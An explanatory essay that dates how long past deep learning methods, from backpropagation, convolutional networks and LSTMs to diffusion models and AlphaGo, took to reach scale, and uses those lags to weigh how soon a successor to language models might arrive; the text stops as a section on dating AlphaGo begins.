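# How long past deep learning ideas took to reach scale, and what that says about a successor to language models

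## The question, the methods involved and how a lag is dated

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing out rules by hand. Its main methods took anywhere from a few years to decades after publication to come into wide use. Those delays are relevant to a current dispute about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models first learn by predicting the next word of human text, and some researchers think such training, at any scale, will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do more or less all the mental work people can do. If they are right, another learning method will have to become the main route to more general AI, and the record of earlier methods is one of the few pieces of evidence about how long such a successor would take.

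Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, is probably the best-known holder of this view. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reported his argument at an October briefing in Seoul that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video but lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. AI can prove theorems, but robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", systems that predict how the physical world will respond to an action and can use those predictions to plan. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating human data brings a system up to a competent human level in many tasks, but that progress then stalls because new theorems and inventions are not in the human record and developers have nearly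 used up the good parts of that record.

This was a common opinion in early 2025. In one survey, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up language models would achieve AGI, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence used the survey in a report it published that March (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

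As of late 2026, many forecasters expect that no successor will be needed, or at least leave no time for one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Their forecast mostly extends current trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and includes no period of waiting for a new method. LeCun could still be right, since an automated researcher might find the successor, but the wait could then be very short.

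Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone outside the AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. The four drivers Todd had named in March 2025 were all still working: pretraining (the imitation stage), reinforcement learning, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and the software that turns a model into an agent. Most of that progress came after the 475 researchers had answered.

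Some recent forecasts are slower. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039. The panel also expected the longest software task that AI could finish with 80% reliability to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. A model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. That is a reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are too late, though a miss on one benchmark over a few months is weak evidence about 2050.

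An estimate of how fast a successor to language models would come matters only in proportion to the chance that one is needed, and informed people put that chance almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

### Two waits

If a successor to language models is needed, the time until it arrives has two parts. The discovery wait runs from today until somebody publishes the key idea, and the idea-to-scale lag runs from that first publication to the method's dominant or decisive large-scale use. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that argues against the view that needing a new method puts AGI far off, treats them separately. It first estimates when a new paradigm might appear, then considers how long the field would need to exploit it.

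If the idea appears D years from now and the lag is L years, the successor reaches scale in D + L years. If the idea is already in print, D is zero and only the rest of the lag remains. For example, if a method was first published four years ago and its lag turns out to be seven years, it will reach scale in three years.

It is quite possible that D is zero. A company is already working on LeCun's approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, so if LeCun has the right method, the discovery wait is over. Silver and Sutton likewise believe that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a strong enough foundation. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which may not have been discovered yet. The key paper may also already exist, with almost nobody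 having noticed it.

Past cases are evidence mainly about the lag, which runs from an idea's first paper to its use at scale, because both dates can be looked up. The discovery wait ends with that first paper, but its start can't be dated. Nobody can say when the field began waiting for the transformer, for example, because nobody knew there was such a thing to wait for. One can estimate the wait from the spacing between big ideas or from a rule of thumb like Lindy's law (what has lasted T years should last about T more), but these are different and weaker kinds of evidence.

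### The methods in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. Training means finding weights that make the network's output useful.

Backpropagation is the standard way of finding a neural network's weights. It measures the error in the network's output, then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule to calculate how each weight affects that error in a single pass. Each weight then changes slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats with new data.

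A convolutional network is a neural network suited to images. It applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so if it can detect an edge or an eye in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. It also has far fewer weights to train than it would with a separate set for every pixel.

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes a sequence, such as speech or text, one item at a time. It has a memory cell, and small trained "gates" control what enters the cell, what stays and what comes out. The cell largely prevents the error signal from fading over long stretches, as it tends to do in simpler sequential networks.

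The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. It uses a mechanism called attention, in which each word in a passage draws information from other words, in proportions that the network computes from the words themselves. This lets training process all the positions in parallel instead of step by step, which suits chips built to do many multiplications at once.

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves that estimate towards r + γ·max Q′, where r is the reward just received, max Q′ is the value of the best action in the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. The original version stores these estimates in a table, which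 deep Q-learning replaces with a neural network.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and it is the usual measure of a training run's size. For a transformer, a common approximation is six operations per weight for each word-piece of training text, so training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion word-pieces takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The last distinction, between imitation learning and learning from experience, applies to all of these designs. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce data that people made, while learning from experience trains a system on the results of its own actions. Silver and Sutton's example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a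 hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. AlphaProof therefore used both methods, and the developers of language models now also add a good deal of reinforcement learning on top of imitation. LeCun plainly does not count that mixture as the successor, but for anyone who does, the successor has already been discovered and perhaps not much lag remains.

### Forecasting from a reference class

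In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out a standard method for using past cases to predict a new one, which Kahneman later called the outside view. The forecaster first sets aside the details of the new case, picks a set of similar past cases (the reference class), and finds out how they turned out, including how widely they varied. The forecaster then adjusts the prediction for the details of the new case.

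Kahneman's own example is a committee in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed they would need about 18 months to two and a half years. Then one of them, a curriculum expert, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished. The rest had taken seven to ten years, and this committee ended up taking eight.

Kahneman and Tversky also gave a rule for the adjustment, which is to start from the average of the class and move towards the intuitive estimate only as far as such estimates have proved accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that past lags averaged ten years, an expert guesses five for the new case, and such guesses correlate with outcomes at 0.2. The corrected forecast is then 10 − 0.2 × (10 − 5), or nine years. Nobody has measured that correlation for forecasts about learning methods, but it is unlikely to be high.

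A list of lags includes only methods that reached scale. Most published methods never do, so they have no lag to record. The past cases therefore show only how long a method takes to reach scale if it eventually succeeds.

The known weakness of the approach is that any case belongs to many classes at once. In a nineteenth-century example from John Venn, nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it, so the two classes give opposite predictions for a consumptive Englishman. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A successor to language models would probably be a deep learning idea, but it would also arrive in an industry with enormous computing resources and challenge an unusually well-funded incumbent. Each description picks out different precedents, and with only a handful of cases in total, adding or dropping one or two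 can move the average by years. Narrowing the class until every case resembles the new one doesn't solve the problem, because soon no cases remain.

### Where a lag starts and ends

Even after the class of methods is settled, each lag needs a start date and an end date, and there are several candidates for both. People have derived lags of both seven and 41 years from the same history of deep learning.

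The earliest possible start is the first derivation, when someone writes down the mathematics, perhaps for a purpose unrelated to neural networks. Next is the first paper in which the method works in a neural network, followed by the first strong result, the paper that makes other researchers take notice. Always counting from the first derivation produces long lags, because nearly every method has some ancestor in older mathematics or physics. Counting from the first strong result makes the lags short but also introduces hindsight, because a paper is often considered strong because of what other people later built on it.

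The lag for learning from experience depends heavily on the chosen start date. Silver and Sutton point out that reinforcement learning had already matched or beaten people at backgammon, Go, Atari games and more before the field largely dropped it in favour of language models. If a new system of this type takes over in 2030, historians could date the idea to the early work on trial-and-error learning and get a lag of decades, or to a 2020s paper that introduced the decisive trick and get a lag of ten years or less.

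The end of a lag can be dated to at least four events: a decisive win on a benchmark the field takes seriously, use by most of the field's researchers, use in the largest training runs of the day, or a product with a mass public. These can be years apart. Astral Codex Ten counts five years for the transformer, from its invention in 2017 to ChatGPT, which it calls the first commercially successful project built on the transformer. The lag is three years if it ends at GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

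None of the four is the arrival of general intelligence. The transformer was the leading method in its field well before anyone could seriously argue that a transformer was close to AGI. So a lag measures how soon a successor might become the leading method, and any further scaling it needed would take additional time.

Each lag compared here runs from the first paper showing the method working in a neural network to the first decisive large-scale success. This starting point excludes distant mathematical ancestors, which nobody could have scaled as a learning method, without waiting for a paper that looks important only in hindsight. The end point does not depend on whether a company chose to sell something. Deciding what counts as "working" or "decisive" still takes judgement, and reasonable people will sometimes differ by a year or two.

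### A worked example: diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, show how much this matters. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the idea from statistical physics. A forward process destroys the structure in the data, such as a picture, in many small steps until only noise is left. The model learns to reverse these steps, and can then make a new picture from pure noise. The paper came with open-source code, so other groups could have taken up the method at once, but few did. At the time, most of the excitement in image generation was about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

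Five years later, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They essentially trained the network to predict the noise in a corrupted image so that a program could subtract it, and the resulting images competed with those from the leading method at the time. In 2022, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 brought diffusion to millions of people.

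The lag for diffusion models depends on which events mark its start and end, even though nobody disputes the dates. It is five years from the first paper in 2015 to the strong result of 2020, two years from that result to mass use, and seven years from the first paper to mass use. The start could also be set much earlier. *Beyond Equilibrium* (2025), a paper on generative processes in complex dynamical systems, cites a 1981 physics article by Giorgio Parisi, whose sampling method a closely related family of models later borrowed. Counting from that article to mass use gives about four decades.

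The common dating rule gives diffusion models a lag of seven years, from the 2015 paper that already had the method working in a neural network to the large-scale success in 2022. A stricter reader might end the count in 2021, when researchers at OpenAI used diffusion to beat the best adversarial networks on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. That gives six years. Counting from Ho, Jain and Abbeel's 2020 paper to 2022 gives two years, and this figure needs the most care. It correctly measures how fast the field moved once the method was visibly good, but a forecaster in 2015 could not have counted from a paper that did not exist yet. For a successor whose first paper came out in 2026, the three lags would mean scale in 2028, 2032 or 2033. The 2028 date assumes that the 2026 paper is already the equivalent of Ho, Jain and Abbeel's paper rather than the 2015 one.

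## Lags of decades: backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTMs

Measured the same way, the lag was 26 years for backpropagation, 32 for convolutional networks and 18 for LSTMs, compared with seven for diffusion models. All three older methods worked from their first papers onwards, but only on small problems, and for most of the wait nobody could be sure they would ever work on large ones.

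### Backpropagation

In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, wrote a master's thesis about rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of nearly every operation, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each error would change the final answer. He worked backwards through the calculation, from the answer to the inputs, to find how sensitive the answer was to each step. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) names this as the first publication of backpropagation. The thesis had nothing to do with neural networks, and hardly anyone read it. According to *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012), Linnainmaa published some of the results in English only in 1976, never promoted them as an efficient way to calculate derivatives, and got little response until Griewank telephoned in the late 1980s.

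The point of backpropagation is to save computation. A backward pass finds how each of a network's n weights affects its error, using a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. The multiple does not grow with n, and Griewank puts it at three for simple functions if one counts only multiplications. Nudging the weights one at a time would take n + 1 runs. For a network with 60 million weights, that means about 60 million runs instead of the equivalent of about three.

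Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, arrived at the same procedure around 1971 and wanted it for neural networks. An online history based largely on old interviews, *backstory of backpropagation*, describes his attempts to get it accepted. His thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later found it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. Marvin Minsky, whose support he sought, objected that everybody knew neurons fire in all-or-nothing spikes, whereas backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly. Werbos earned the degree in 1974 by using the procedure to fit a statistical model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation. According to Schmidhuber's online post *Who invented backpropagation?*, the thesis contained only some "preliminary" discussion of neural networks. A 1978 journal paper advertised the method, but the appendix explaining it was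 cut because of a page limit. Werbos got the method into print for a wider readership in *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis* (1982), which listed artificial intelligence and "neuron modelling" among its uses.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in the same year without having heard of Werbos. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked with him, argued that it would get stuck in local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. Hinton then spent more than a year on a competing method, the Boltzmann machine, before giving backpropagation another chance. None of the ten students in the group would program it, so Hinton did it himself over a weekend.

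*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) demonstrated backpropagation on tiny problems. One network learned to detect whether a pattern of six binary inputs was symmetrical, which took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns. Another trained on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, such as who Colin's aunts were, and also got the remaining four right. Readers were impressed that the hidden units, those between input and output, had come to represent useful things that nobody had specified, such as which generation a person belonged to. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, an early and famous type of neural network, could not do this because only their last layer learned. But Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with several learning layers from 1965, one layer at a time. Schmidhuber credits a network that Shun-ichi Amari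 built with a student soon afterwards with learning useful internal representations about two decades before Rumelhart's.

Neural network researchers adopted backpropagation quickly. Terrence Sejnowski used it to train NETtalk, a program with 18,629 weights that learned to pronounce English text and appeared on prime-time television. In 1990, Werbos called backpropagation the field's most widely used tool in *Backpropagation Through Time*. If a lag ended when most of a field's researchers had adopted a method, this one would have lasted about four years. But the field was small, and its networks were shallow. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that networks with many layers, which should have performed best, proved very hard to train, and that many researchers wrongly concluded that starting from random weights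 was hopeless.

That opinion lasted a long time. Before 2010 many specialists thought a deep network first needed a separate stage of training without labels. That year Dan Cireşan, in Schmidhuber's group, trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games, and set a record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A reviewer called it a "wake-up call". But MNIST was a small, easy dataset, and most computer vision researchers paid more attention to what happened in 2012.

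The common dating rule starts the lag for backpropagation in 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed a general audience that it worked in neural networks. Werbos had proposed that use earlier. Rumelhart and colleagues also credit Yann LeCun and David Parker with independently discovering variants, and LeCun's appeared in 1985, so a strict reader could start the lag a year earlier.

### Convolutional networks

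Kunihiko Fukushima built the first deep convolutional network, the neocognitron, and described it in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980. Like many later designs, it alternated convolutional layers with layers that blurred the result slightly, so that a shape would produce much the same response if it moved a little. The neocognitron learned to tell apart a handful of simple patterns wherever they appeared. It learned without labels or backpropagation, so nothing tuned its early layers to the network's final task.

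Alex Waibel combined shared weights with backpropagation for speech in 1987. LeCun's team at Bell Labs did the same for images in 1989, using handwritten zip codes supplied by the US Postal Service. According to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, the dataset contained 9,298 digits from mail that had passed through Buffalo, New York. The team trained the network on 7,291 of them. The images were 16 pixels square, and the network had about 1,000 units. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) emphasises in its abstract that a single network did everything from the preprocessed image to the predicted digit. Karpathy believes this was the earliest real-world application of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation (*Deep Neural Nets*).

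The network read digits well, but not well enough to sort the mail alone. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, reported a 1% error rate if the system could decline to read about 9% of the digits. If the refusals were independent, it would read all five digits of a zip code in only about 62% of cases (0.91^5), and a person would have to read at least one digit in each of the others. The digits also came already separated, one to an image, and the system was far from able to recognise an object somewhere in an ordinary photograph.

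LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner published LeNet-5 in 1998. It had about 60,000 trainable weights and misread fewer than 1% of MNIST digits without rejecting any as unreadable. Their paper also described a cheque-reading system built on convolutional networks, which banks were already using to read several million cheques a day. The method was a commercial success 14 years before most computer vision researchers took an interest in it.

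GPUs then made much larger networks practical. Researchers had run convolutional networks on them by 2006, but Cireşan's 2011 network, later called DanNet, was deeper and much faster. According to Schmidhuber, it won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012: recognizing Chinese handwriting, recognizing traffic signs, outlining structures in microscope images, and detecting cancer in medical images. In the traffic-sign contest, it was more accurate than people.

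### AlexNet, where both histories end

The 2012 ImageNet challenge changed the field. Entrants had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the program's top five. AlexNet, the entry by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used the best features that specialists had designed by hand.

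AlexNet, a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, had eight layers of trainable weights, with 60 million weights and 650,000 units. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with three gigabytes of memory. (These figures are for the basic network; the contest entry was a variant.) One card could not hold the whole network, so the team put half on each, and the halves exchanged information only at certain layers. The team also used a simpler unit, which passes positive signals through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In a smaller test network, this unit reached a given training error six times faster than the traditional S-shaped one.

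Little in AlexNet was new in kind, but it had about 650 times as many units as the 1989 postcode network and learned from about 165 times as many images. Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that their design resembled Cireşan's, and wrote that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They clearly thought that computing power and data explained much of the wait, though how much these actually explain is a separate question.

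The common dating rule requires a decisive success at large scale, and the 2012 ImageNet win fits it better than DanNet's win in 2011, though there is a good case for the earlier date. DanNet, a GPU-trained convolutional network, won first and beat people at recognizing traffic signs. But that contest had 43 categories and about 50,000 images, and its results did not persuade most vision researchers to change methods. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, not long before their own win, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The choice of date matters a good deal for credit, but it changes each lag by only one year.

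A more serious problem for forecasting is that the lags for backpropagation and convolutional networks, 26 and 32 years, both end with AlexNet, so they are not independent observations. If AlexNet had come five years later, both lags would have been five years longer. The six-year difference between them reflects only when each method started, not how long a method takes to succeed once it exists.

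Counting all three methods in this section separately gives an average lag of about 25 years. Treating backpropagation and convolutional networks as one case, with a lag of 29 years, gives an average of 23.5, but this rests on two cases instead of three, so a forecaster should be less confident in it. The LSTM is not a fully separate case either. Engineers trained it with backpropagation on the same kinds of chip, and its greatest successes came after AlexNet led large companies to invest in neural networks. Ilya Sutskever also co-wrote both the AlexNet paper and the 2014 paper that made LSTMs famous for translation.

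### LSTMs

The LSTM grew out of the 1991 diploma thesis of Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's. The thesis explained why networks that read a sequence one item at a time could not learn connections between distant items. During training, the error signal has to travel back through every step. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, then after 100 steps it has shrunk to 0.9^100, or less than 0.003% of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from the early items. If each step multiplies it by 1.1 instead, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable.

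Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was the LSTM's memory cell, which multiplies the error passing through it by exactly one. They described it in a technical report in 1995 and the main journal paper in 1997. The LSTM could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart on artificial tasks, but it had not yet done anything useful with real speech or text.

The original LSTM cell could add to its memory but not clear it, so on a long continuous stream the stored values could grow until they were useless. In 1999 and 2000 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a "forget gate", which learns when to reset the cell. Nearly everyone later used this version.

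Schmidhuber's students and their collaborators made most of the steady improvements to the LSTM in the 2000s. Alex Graves led its first successful application to speech in 2004. In 2006 the group introduced connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that let a network learn from a recording and its transcript without anyone marking where each sound began. Speech results from LSTMs trained with CTC followed in 2007. In 2009 an LSTM trained with CTC won three competitions in connected handwriting, in French, Farsi and Arabic. Schmidhuber writes that industry then took an enormous interest.

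In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all at Google, applied LSTMs to translation. One LSTM converted an English sentence into a list of numbers, and another produced a French sentence from that list. Their system scored 34.8 on a standard test using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a conventional system built from a table of phrases. The lead was small, but the neural system had learned the entire task from pairs of sentences.

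Google's voice recognition switched to LSTMs trained with CTC in 2015. Its translation service followed in 2016 with a system that used eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation. When people compared translations of simple, isolated sentences, the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based one it replaced. According to Schmidhuber, LSTMs by then accounted for more than a quarter of the computing that Google's data centres spent on running trained neural networks, compared with 5% for convolutional networks. In 2017, Facebook was using LSTMs for more than 30 billion translations a week.

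Another Google team published the transformer that same year, and it soon displaced the LSTM in language research. LSTMs remained in use longer in products and reinforcement learning. In 2019, Google's on-device speech recognition still used one, as did the DeepMind program that beat a professional at the video game StarCraft.

For the LSTM, the common dating rule gives 18 years, from the 1997 paper to Google's voice recognition in 2015. The end date is more debatable than for the other two methods because no single contest was decisive. Ending at the 2009 handwriting prizes would give 12 years, and ending at Google's translation system would give 19. The handwriting competitions were specialised and seem too small to count as a large-scale success, though someone who accepts DanNet's wins as decisive should probably accept these too.

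### The priority disputes

Researchers have argued for decades, sometimes bitterly, about who invented these methods. When Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber publicly objected that the citation credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented it, as reported in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020). Schmidhuber is a party to several such disputes, and he acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest in his history. But his dates for Linnainmaa and Werbos agree with Griewank's, and Griewank has no obvious stake in who gets credit for neural networks.

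For a forecaster, what counts is how far each claim would move the start of the clock.

| Method and end point | Possible start | Lag in years | Difference from the common dating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, to AlexNet (2012) | 1960: Henry Kelley's precursor in control theory | 52 | +26 |
| | 1970: Linnainmaa's thesis | 42 | +16 |
| | 1974: Werbos's thesis | 38 | +12 |
| | 1982: Werbos's published paper | 30 | +4 |
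| | **1986: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams** | **26** | **0** |
| Convolutional networks, to AlexNet (2012) | 1979: Fukushima's report in Japanese | 33 | +1 |
| | **1980: Fukushima's paper in English** | **32** | **0** |
| | 1987: Waibel's speech network | 25 | −7 |
| | 1989: LeCun's postcode network | 23 | −9 |
| | 1998: LeNet-5 | 14 | −18 |
| LSTM, to Google voice recognition (2015) | 1991: Hochreiter's thesis | 24 | +6 |
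| | 1995: technical report | 20 | +2 |
| | **1997: main paper** | **18** | **0** |
| | 2000: forget gate | 15 | −3 |

Fukushima's row is probably the most contested for forecasting purposes. The rule counts the lag from the neocognitron because it was a working neural network with the right architecture. But the network that won in 2012 was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation. If the training is part of the idea, the starting date is 1989 or 1987, and the lag is 23 to 25 years.

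For backpropagation, *backstory of backpropagation* distinguishes priority (having the idea first) from paternity (having later work build on it). By its account, Linnainmaa has priority but no paternity, Rumelhart has paternity but no priority, and Werbos has both. The rule used here mostly follows paternity, because Linnainmaa's method was in an unread Finnish thesis about rounding errors. Neural network researchers could in principle have used it, but they would have had to find the thesis and recognise what the method was for.

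The same distinction affects how long the wait would be if a successor to language models is already in print. If the successor is as well known as backpropagation was in 1986, only the rest of its lag remains. If it is as obscure as backpropagation was in 1970, someone still has to find or reinvent it. Rumelhart reinvented backpropagation in 1982, 12 years after it was first published, and the widely read paper followed in 1986. In a case like that, the discovery wait would count as zero, but the field would be no closer to using the method. However, at least four people came up with backpropagation independently between 1970 and 1985, which suggests that an overlooked paper need not delay an idea forever.

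### What happened during the waits

People used or developed these methods during most of the years before they reached scale. Backpropagation had users even before the neural network community knew about it. In the early 1970s Werbos built it into a command in a statistics package at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where anyone on the system could use it, and later applied it to a model of the natural gas market, as he described in 1988. By 1990 engineers were using it for pattern recognition and to diagnose faults in equipment. Convolutional networks were reading cheques by the late 1990s, and in 2010 Schmidhuber's group took DanNet to the steelmaker ArcelorMittal to find defects in steel. The LSTM fits this pattern least well because its results before 2009 were mainly academic, although its inventors and their students never stopped working on it.

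The long lags measure the time until a method took over, and it could be useful well before then. A successor to language models might likewise spend years making money in a narrow business, which would be evidence that it works but poor evidence of how soon it would spread. Convolutional networks were applied to reading postcodes in 1989, 23 years before they took over, and to inspecting steel in 2010, two years before. An observer who saw only one of these applications would have had trouble telling whether the takeover was two years away or 23.

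The length of a method's wait is also a poor guide to how long it will stay on top. Convolutional networks waited 32 years and then led computer vision for about nine, until transformers overtook them on the main image benchmarks around 2021, though they are still widely used. The LSTM waited 18 years and then clearly led language processing for about three, or perhaps five counting the slower turnover in commercial products. Backpropagation has trained the leading systems in every year since 2012, including the transformers that replaced the other two, and nothing seems close to replacing it.

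Part of the reason may be that backpropagation is a method for training networks, while convolutional networks and LSTMs are network designs, which can be replaced without changing the training method. A successor to language models could be a new training method or a new design. LeCun's world models, for example, would change what a network learns to predict but would still use backpropagation. If the successor is mainly a new design or training goal built on existing tools, it need not take the full 26 years that backpropagation did.

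## Lags of a few years: deep Q-learning to AlphaGo, transformers to GPT-3

Transformers took three years to get from their first paper to a decisive success, and reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning took two. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, came about two years after deep Q-learning in 2013 but did not use Q-learning. People often cite that gap as a third short lag, although it runs from the start of one method to the success of another.

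### Deep Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. The original method stored its estimates of each action's value in a table, which works for a small maze but not for a video game, where the same screen rarely comes up twice. A neural network can give estimates for situations that weren't in its training data.

Three years later, Gerald Tesauro at IBM got a similar approach to work with TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It used a network with one hidden layer to estimate how good each position was. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes its play as superhuman. Other researchers had less success with the approach on chess, Go and checkers, and many came to believe that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead a program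 into a wide range of positions. Theorists also showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without limit. Most of the field went back to simple weighted sums of features, which had better guarantees of convergence.

A few people kept working on Q-learning with neural networks. Long-Ji Lin trained a small network this way in the early 1990s, and Martin Riedmiller published another version in 2005. Riedmiller later co-wrote the Atari paper of December 2013 with Mnih and others at DeepMind, then a small London company.

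Their program received only the pixels of the last four frames and the score, and a convolutional network estimated Q for each possible joystick action. To keep the training stable, they used Lin's experience replay, in which the program stored its last million steps and trained on random samples from them. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever the program was doing at the time. With the same settings for all seven games, the program beat every earlier method on six and an expert human player on three.

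In a larger study of 49 games, published in *Nature* in February 2015, the program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. A few games stayed very hard, and it took until 2020 for a more elaborate system to succeed across a standard set of 57, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

### What AlphaGo was made of

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, according to a timeline from the University of Alberta. Around the end of that year, DeepMind and a group in Edinburgh independently trained deep networks to predict expert Go moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) recall in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that a win over any professional had seemed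 at least a decade away.

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. The team trained a 13-layer convolutional network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups.

A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned by policy gradients, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. After a game, the program changes each weight w in proportion to z · ∂log p(a|s)/∂w, where p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to move a, which it played in position s, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This makes every move in a won game slightly more likely and every move in a lost game slightly less likely. Many of those moves did not affect the result, but over enough games the good moves become more likely because they appear in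 wins more often than bad ones do. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The team also trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When it learned from complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. So the team had the self-play network generate 30 million games and trained the value network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

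During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, a method published in 2006 by Rémi Coulom and, separately, by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. The search tries thousands of continuations and spends more time on moves that have done well so far. To judge each position it reached, AlphaGo averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a quick, rough playout to the end of the game.

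AlphaGo's tree search keeps a number called Q(s, a) for each move, which may be one reason its method is confused with Q-learning. That number is just the average of the evaluations the search found beyond the move, and AlphaGo never uses Q-learning's update rule. Silver and colleagues cite the Atari work only as an example of what deep convolutional networks can do. The two projects shared a company and several researchers, including David Silver, and the Atari results presumably made it easier to get money for Go, but these links don't make AlphaGo a scaled-up version of deep Q-learning.

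Imitating human games also mattered more than people tend to remember. AlphaGo's search took its candidate moves from the network trained on human games, because this worked better than using the stronger self-play network. The reason is presumably that people consider a wider variety of good moves. The self-play network contributed to the finished program only by generating the games used to train the value network.

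AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without human games. It used one network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner. At each turn, tree search found better moves than the network could find alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the game's result, which made the next search stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 with search. Its network alone was rated 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo Zero did not use Q-learning either.

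### Dating AlphaGo

AlphaGo combined ideas of very different ages. The table counts from each of them to the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016.

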